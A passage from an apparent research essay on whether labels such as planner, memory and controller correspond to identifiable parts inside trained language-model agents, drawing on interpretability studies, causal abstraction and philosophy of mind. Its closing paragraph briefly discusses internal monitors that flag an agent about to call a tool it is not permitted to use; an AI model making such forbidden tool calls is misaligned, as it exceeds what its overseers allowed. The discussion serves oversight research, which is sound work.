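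In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use shared mechanisms for two social abilities, theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning. They call this sharing functional integration. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Pragmatic reasoning is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. In one of their stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look first.

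The researchers used such stories to select theory-of-mind units in 20 general language models and set those units to zero. Accuracy on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks fell further than when they removed the least responsive units. This supports some sharing between the two abilities, but two results weaken the case. The loss on pragmatic tasks was not credibly larger than the loss on general language tests, and units selected with stories about communication, which should be closest to pragmatics, did not show the predicted effects. Removing theory-of-mind units also harmed the models' ability to track objects, so the shared mechanism may keep track of people and things without specifically representing minds.

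Han and colleagues' language tasks covered grammar and word meaning but not pragmatics, so their results are compatible with pragmatics and social reasoning sharing mechanisms. If the two do share mechanisms, the boundary between language and social reasoning depends on which language tasks researchers include.

### Modules by subject and modules by role

Han and colleagues provide good evidence that training can produce specialised groups of neurons, at least for language and formal reasoning. But these groups are specialised by subject matter rather than by role, as the parts of agent frameworks are. In those frameworks, the same planner should help plan a holiday, a proof or a conversation.

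The 46-task study would probably miss parts such as a planner or a memory. If the same neurons did the planning in every domain, they would add to the overlap between domains and make the model look less modular. The tasks also require only a single answer, so there is no series of actions to plan. And the researchers scored MLP neurons but not attention heads, which a memory would probably need to fetch information from earlier in the text.

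None of these studies has tested for a planner, memory and controller in the same way. The test would need tasks that vary role and subject separately, such as planning a search, recalling an earlier result and deciding whether to stop, each in travel, medicine and programming. If a planner existed, planning a trip should share more top neurons with planning a medical search than with recalling a hotel price.

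Comparing hard and easy arithmetic comes fairly close to testing the units' role. In people, the multiple-demand network supports working memory, attention and control across many subjects, so harder problems should engage it more in any subject. But AlKhamissi et al. and Jamaa et al. used only arithmetic to find the units, and the results were mostly negative. Han et al. used arithmetic, logic and code to represent the same network, so their "formal reasoning" neurons may be specific to those subjects.

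*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) divides the work more by function. It identifies attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for eight functions, including retrieval, inference and decision making, and compares disabling them with disabling random heads. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) applies a similar approach to models that also process images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the selected heads served more than one function, and disabling heads for recalling knowledge also impaired decision making. This could be because decisions depend on recalled knowledge or because the functions are not fully separable. These functions are steps in answering a question and do not include choosing actions over a long task.

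Kisako and colleagues tested how models choose which operation to do first in an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5", a small step that resembles planning. People would normally make this choice as part of the calculation. But neither the circuit for choosing the first operation nor the circuit for arithmetic could fully do the other's task. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may calculate without first working out the order of operations, perhaps by memorised results or a collection of shortcuts.

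## Whether the labels name parts or only describe behaviour

The labels "planner", "memory" and "controller" are ambiguous when people apply them to an agent trained as a single model. Suppose that a model gets "6 + 2 * 5" right without ever working out which operation comes first. It would be true to say that the model plans the calculation if we meant only that its answers respect the order of operations, but false if we meant that something inside it chooses the order. The labels might refer to parts that training has rebuilt inside the network, to patterns in behaviour, to the whole system of model, context and tools, or to nothing any more. The answer may differ from label to label.

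### Labels that lapse with the scaffold

In a pipeline agent, "planner" names a prompt or a piece of code. If a developer deletes it and trains one model to do the whole task, the word no longer names a part. Looking for the planner in that model would be like looking for the operator in an automatic telephone exchange, which still connects calls although no single component does the operator's job.

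Sang and colleagues come closest to this position when they call the trained policy monolithic. But they also say that training moves planning, tool use and memory inside the model, which could mean either that the model contains a distinct part for each or only that it learns the behaviour. One of their examples, MemoryLLM, does have a distinct memory store inside the model, a set of vectors that it updates as it processes text. When they say that OpenAI's o1 internalised planning, they mean that it learned to plan, which implies nothing about where in the network the planning happens.

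This position correctly puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a trained network has a planner. The planner in an older agent's code is no reason to expect one in a trained network. But a trained network can still have one, since researchers found a planner in the Sokoban network even though nobody wrote one for it.

### Parts that training rebuilds

A network that has to plan in many kinds of task could learn to plan separately for each. But training might favour a shared planner, because the network would then need to learn the skill only once. In that case, "planner" would again name a part of the network.

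Sumers and colleagues asked how agent design would change as models grew stronger. GPT-2 was too weak to run an agent by itself, GPT-3 could reason from a few examples, and only GPT-4 began to evaluate its own work fairly reliably. They then imagined a later model, "GPT-N", that would carry out the whole decision loop of their CoALA framework in its context. It would list the possible actions, simulate and evaluate each one, and keep its entire long-term memory in a very long window. A still later model, "GPT-N+1", would do all this in its neurons, without writing down any reasoning. They thought both models unlikely in the immediate future, but suggested that even then CoALA could help researchers find and interpret the model's hidden circuits.

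They also expected smaller improvements to change how much each component matters. For example, a longer context window could make long-term memory less important, and stronger reasoning could let an agent plan further ahead. Some labels might therefore outlast others.

The framework can reasonably guide the search for parts, but it doesn't show that they exist. Researchers who look only for a planner, a memory and a controller may miss parts that no agent framework lists. For instance, the J-space in Claude doesn't fit well into any of CoALA's categories.

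How separate a part has to be depends on what "module" means. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions inside each room. If the temperature starts out uneven, it soon evens out within each room, but differences between rooms last much longer. We can therefore study one room on its own over a few minutes, but not over a day. By this standard, part of a network can count as a planner even if it exchanges information with the rest, as long as altering it affects planning much more than anything else.

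Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are fast and automatic, deal with one kind of input, and work without access to most of what the person knows. In one visual illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because that knowledge doesn't reach the part of vision that judges length. He thought that perception and language had such modules, but that deciding what to believe or do didn't, because it can draw on anything the person knows.

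Even people have no planning module by Fodor's standard, so it would be odd to require one of a language model. Simon's weaker sense of "module" suits agent labels better, because a research agent's planner should be able to use everything the agent has read.

### Labels as descriptions of behaviour

We can also use the labels without claiming that any part corresponds to them. Robert Cummins, a philosopher of psychology, argued in the 1970s that we can explain a complicated ability by breaking it into simpler ones and showing how they combine. Finding a film director's birthplace, for example, requires the abilities to choose a search, keep the director's name available, and recognise the answer. This method, called functional analysis, doesn't identify which structures provide each ability, and one structure might provide all three.

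The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of description in *Vision* (1982). For a cash register, the top level is the problem it solves, adding prices. The middle level is how it represents the numbers and the steps it follows, such as adding digits and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which might be gears or transistors. Someone who says that a search agent plans may mean only that it picks searches in a sensible order, which is a top-level description. CoALA's loop is harder to read as only a top-level description because it gives steps (proposing, evaluating and selecting actions), and a network can pick good actions without following those steps.

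In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett gives a reason to take descriptions seriously even when they don't name parts. Physicists are right to use an object's centre of gravity because it makes the object's motion easy to predict, even though it isn't a piece of matter that anyone could remove. Dennett contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He treats beliefs and desires similarly, as patterns that let us predict people without following every process in their brains.

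Data has a pattern if some description of it is shorter than listing all of it. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with six versions of a checkerboard image, each noisier than the last. Every version is 65 KB uncompressed. Compression reduces the clean one to 1 KB and the third to 30 KB, but it cannot shrink the noisiest at all.

We can apply the same test to an agent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions to stop or continue searching, which take 1,000 bits to list, and the rule "it stops when a page contains the answer" is wrong about only 50 of them. Anyone who can see the pages can then reconstruct every decision from the rule and a list of the exceptions, which takes a little under 300 bits. The rule therefore describes a real pattern, whatever produces it inside the network.

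But a misleading description can also pass this test. The library-catalogue agent usually stopped around its fifth search, so a rule based on the search count would compress its decisions fairly well, even though the count had no effect on them. Good compression shows that a description fits the agent's normal behaviour, but that description can fail as soon as someone changes the agent or its task.

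Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out, and that it becomes a full explanation once someone fills in that structure. In a blog post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychology and neuroscience describe aspects of the same mechanisms. On this view, "planner" is a placeholder, and nobody has fully explained an agent's planning until they find the structure it stands for.

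Other philosophers resist this conclusion. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, treats functional analysis and mechanistic explanation as different kinds of explanation by idealised models, so one is not just an unfinished version of the other. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* traces the dispute to the nature of tasks. If we can say what a task consists of without mentioning any mechanism, analysing the task differs from describing the mechanism that performs it.

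That condition seems to hold for at least some agent tasks. Answering a question may require finding a director's name before the director's birthplace, whether a person, a pipeline or a single network answers it. The order comes from the question, so finding it in an agent's behaviour tells us little about the agent's parts. Piccinini and Craver's objection is stronger when someone uses "planner" to explain why one agent does better than another at the same task, because the difference must then lie in the agents.

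### Labels for the whole system

We could instead apply the labels to the model together with its context and tools. An agent that writes a plan, rereads it before each search and crosses off finished steps does its planning partly in the text. Examining only the weights would miss that part of the planner, just as it would miss any memory the agent keeps in notes on disk.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar view of people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it whenever he needs one. They count the notebook as part of Otto's memory because it does what memory does for other people.

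For software agents, Sumers and colleagues come closest to this position. They treat whatever an agent controls as part of the agent, which can include external stores and programs. They count running code on the agent's own virtual machine as reasoning, but running the same code on someone else's machine as an action on the environment.

Some experiments on agents support this position. MEMENTO's accuracy drops without its notes, and changing the prompt's template can change whether a model calls a tool. But calling the notes the agent's memory doesn't explain how the model decides what to write in them, or why it sometimes ignores them. Parts found this way can also stop working when someone changes the scaffold. When researchers reformatted a web agent's list of actions, their steering lost much of its effect.

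### When a description is true of a network

We need a rule for matching descriptions to networks before we can say that a network "has" a planner. Causal abstraction is the most developed such rule, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Roughly, a simpler model is true of a network if matching interventions on the two give matching results.

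Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and decides whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two matched pairs count as alike, and so do two mismatched pairs. A simple model of the task has two inner variables:

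- B₁ records whether the first pair matches.
- B₂ records whether the second pair matches.

The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. To test whether a network works this way, we run it on two inputs and move its version of B₂ from one run to the other.

| | B₁: first pair matches? | B₂: second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1: two diamonds, a smile and a frown | Yes | No | No |
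| Input 2: a circle and a square, two smiles | No | Yes | No |
| Input 1 with B₂ taken from input 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The network should now answer yes, although it answered no to both original inputs. If it does so for this swap and all the others, including swaps of B₁, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols, for every allowed intervention *i*:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

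The function ω turns an intervention on the network L into the matching intervention on the simple model H, and τ translates L's activations into values of H's variables. We get the same result whether we intervene on L and translate the outcome with τ, or translate the intervention with ω and run H.

In trained networks, B₁ and B₂ usually don't correspond to separate neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on this task in which researchers could not match the variables to sets of neurons. After rotating a layer's activation space, the researchers could match each variable to a group of directions. Patching and steering experiments on language models often also assume that information lies along directions.

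For an agent, the two variables might be what to look up next and whether it has found the answer. If researchers could swap each variable separately and get the expected change in behaviour across many tasks, "planner" and "controller" would name parts of the agent as well as describe its behaviour.

### Mappings that fit almost anything

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, so it rules out almost nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof relies on a few mild assumptions, mainly that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that its activations can be set to produce any output.

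Roughly, the result holds because, if the activations identify the input, a sufficiently flexible translation function can compute the algorithm's output after an intervention and select activations that make the network produce it. The match is then stronger evidence about the function than about the network.

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches (B₁), computes the final answer in a separate step, and outputs that answer. No part of the circuit holds B₂. But we can recover B₂ by checking whether B₁ equals the final answer, so the two-variable model fits the circuit after a suitable translation. Setting B₁ in the translated version means rewriting how the circuit computes its final answer, which is much odder than changing a stored value.

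Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one inner variable for the order of the names. They scored each mapping by the share of swaps after which the network's output matched the algorithm's. A flexible mapping scored 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The models were Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, which are general text predictors, not agents.

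One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings matched the algorithm well only after training, and the match improved roughly as the model's own ability did. But the restriction needs a justification, because networks may not store everything along directions. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that don't, although they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear mappings may learn some of the task.

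Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that networks implement a great many algorithms in this thin sense, but argue that most of those algorithms explain nothing. A good explanation should predict what happens on inputs that researchers didn't use to find it. For example, a child who really compares pairs should also manage up and down arrows. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this argument, because their mapping failed on test sentences with names missing from its training data.

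For agent labels, testing the mapping on new tasks is a better reply than restricting the mapping. A mapping that identifies a "planner" in travel questions but fails on medical ones doesn't justify the general label, however well it scores on travel. Linear mappings can fail in the same way, so they also need testing on new tasks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights as another safeguard. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion using standard statistics. The paper gets a similar result from a language model with random weights, where a probe could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative. It calls this comparison a low bar because it removes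 some false findings but doesn't show that the remaining ones are the only possible explanation.

### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

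The researchers found 85 circuits that each gave all the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two different algorithms and searched for them in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

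Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five made the problem worse, raising the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. Agents learn many tasks, so their circuits may also be less ambiguous, but nobody has shown that the ambiguity disappears in large models.

The number of circuits probably overstates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, which shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour alone but not that the intact network depends on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour. Some of the competing explanations may therefore describe real backups, and more specific interventions could show which pathway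 the network normally uses. Identifying that pathway would not help choose among the hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian equations describe the same motion using different quantities and make identical predictions. If two accounts of an agent's planner predict the same result for every intervention anyone wants to make, choosing between them may not matter.

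*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible choices of method and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Two research teams could therefore each report a planner in the same agent but predict different effects from removing it. They should test both candidates on the same new tasks with the same interventions before treating either one as the planner.

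### What a descriptive label can do

A label that names no part can still help us compare agents. We can ask how well Context-Folding and MEMENTO remember without knowing how either model decides what to keep. Sumers and colleagues expect CoALA to help sort the tasks on which agents succeed and fail, regardless of how much of the work moves into the model. We can also use such labels to predict failures. An agent that keeps only short summaries will probably do badly when a question depends on a detail from fifty steps earlier, and a developer can test for this before releasing the agent.

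The labels also help people design new agents. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), developers rarely search through the possible designs and often rely on intuition. The paper proposes using established models from psychology and AI as templates. A template can be a good starting point even if a model trained on it later performs the task differently.

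If a label only describes behaviour, a designer can't use it to identify a part to replace. When AgentFlow's planner was weak, its developers could train that component without changing the others. If Search-R1 plans badly, its developers can give it more tasks that need planning, but the training may change the same weights that it uses to read pages and write answers, so they would have to test everything again.

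A description of behaviour also can't tell an overseer where to look inside the model. If a company wants an alarm that goes off when an agent is about to use a tool it shouldn't, knowing that the agent behaves as if it had a controller doesn't help, whereas the tool-call vector gives a particular layer and direction to watch in one model. A description of normal behaviour is also most likely to be wrong when the agent meets an unfamiliar situation or has just had more training, which is when an alarm would be most useful.
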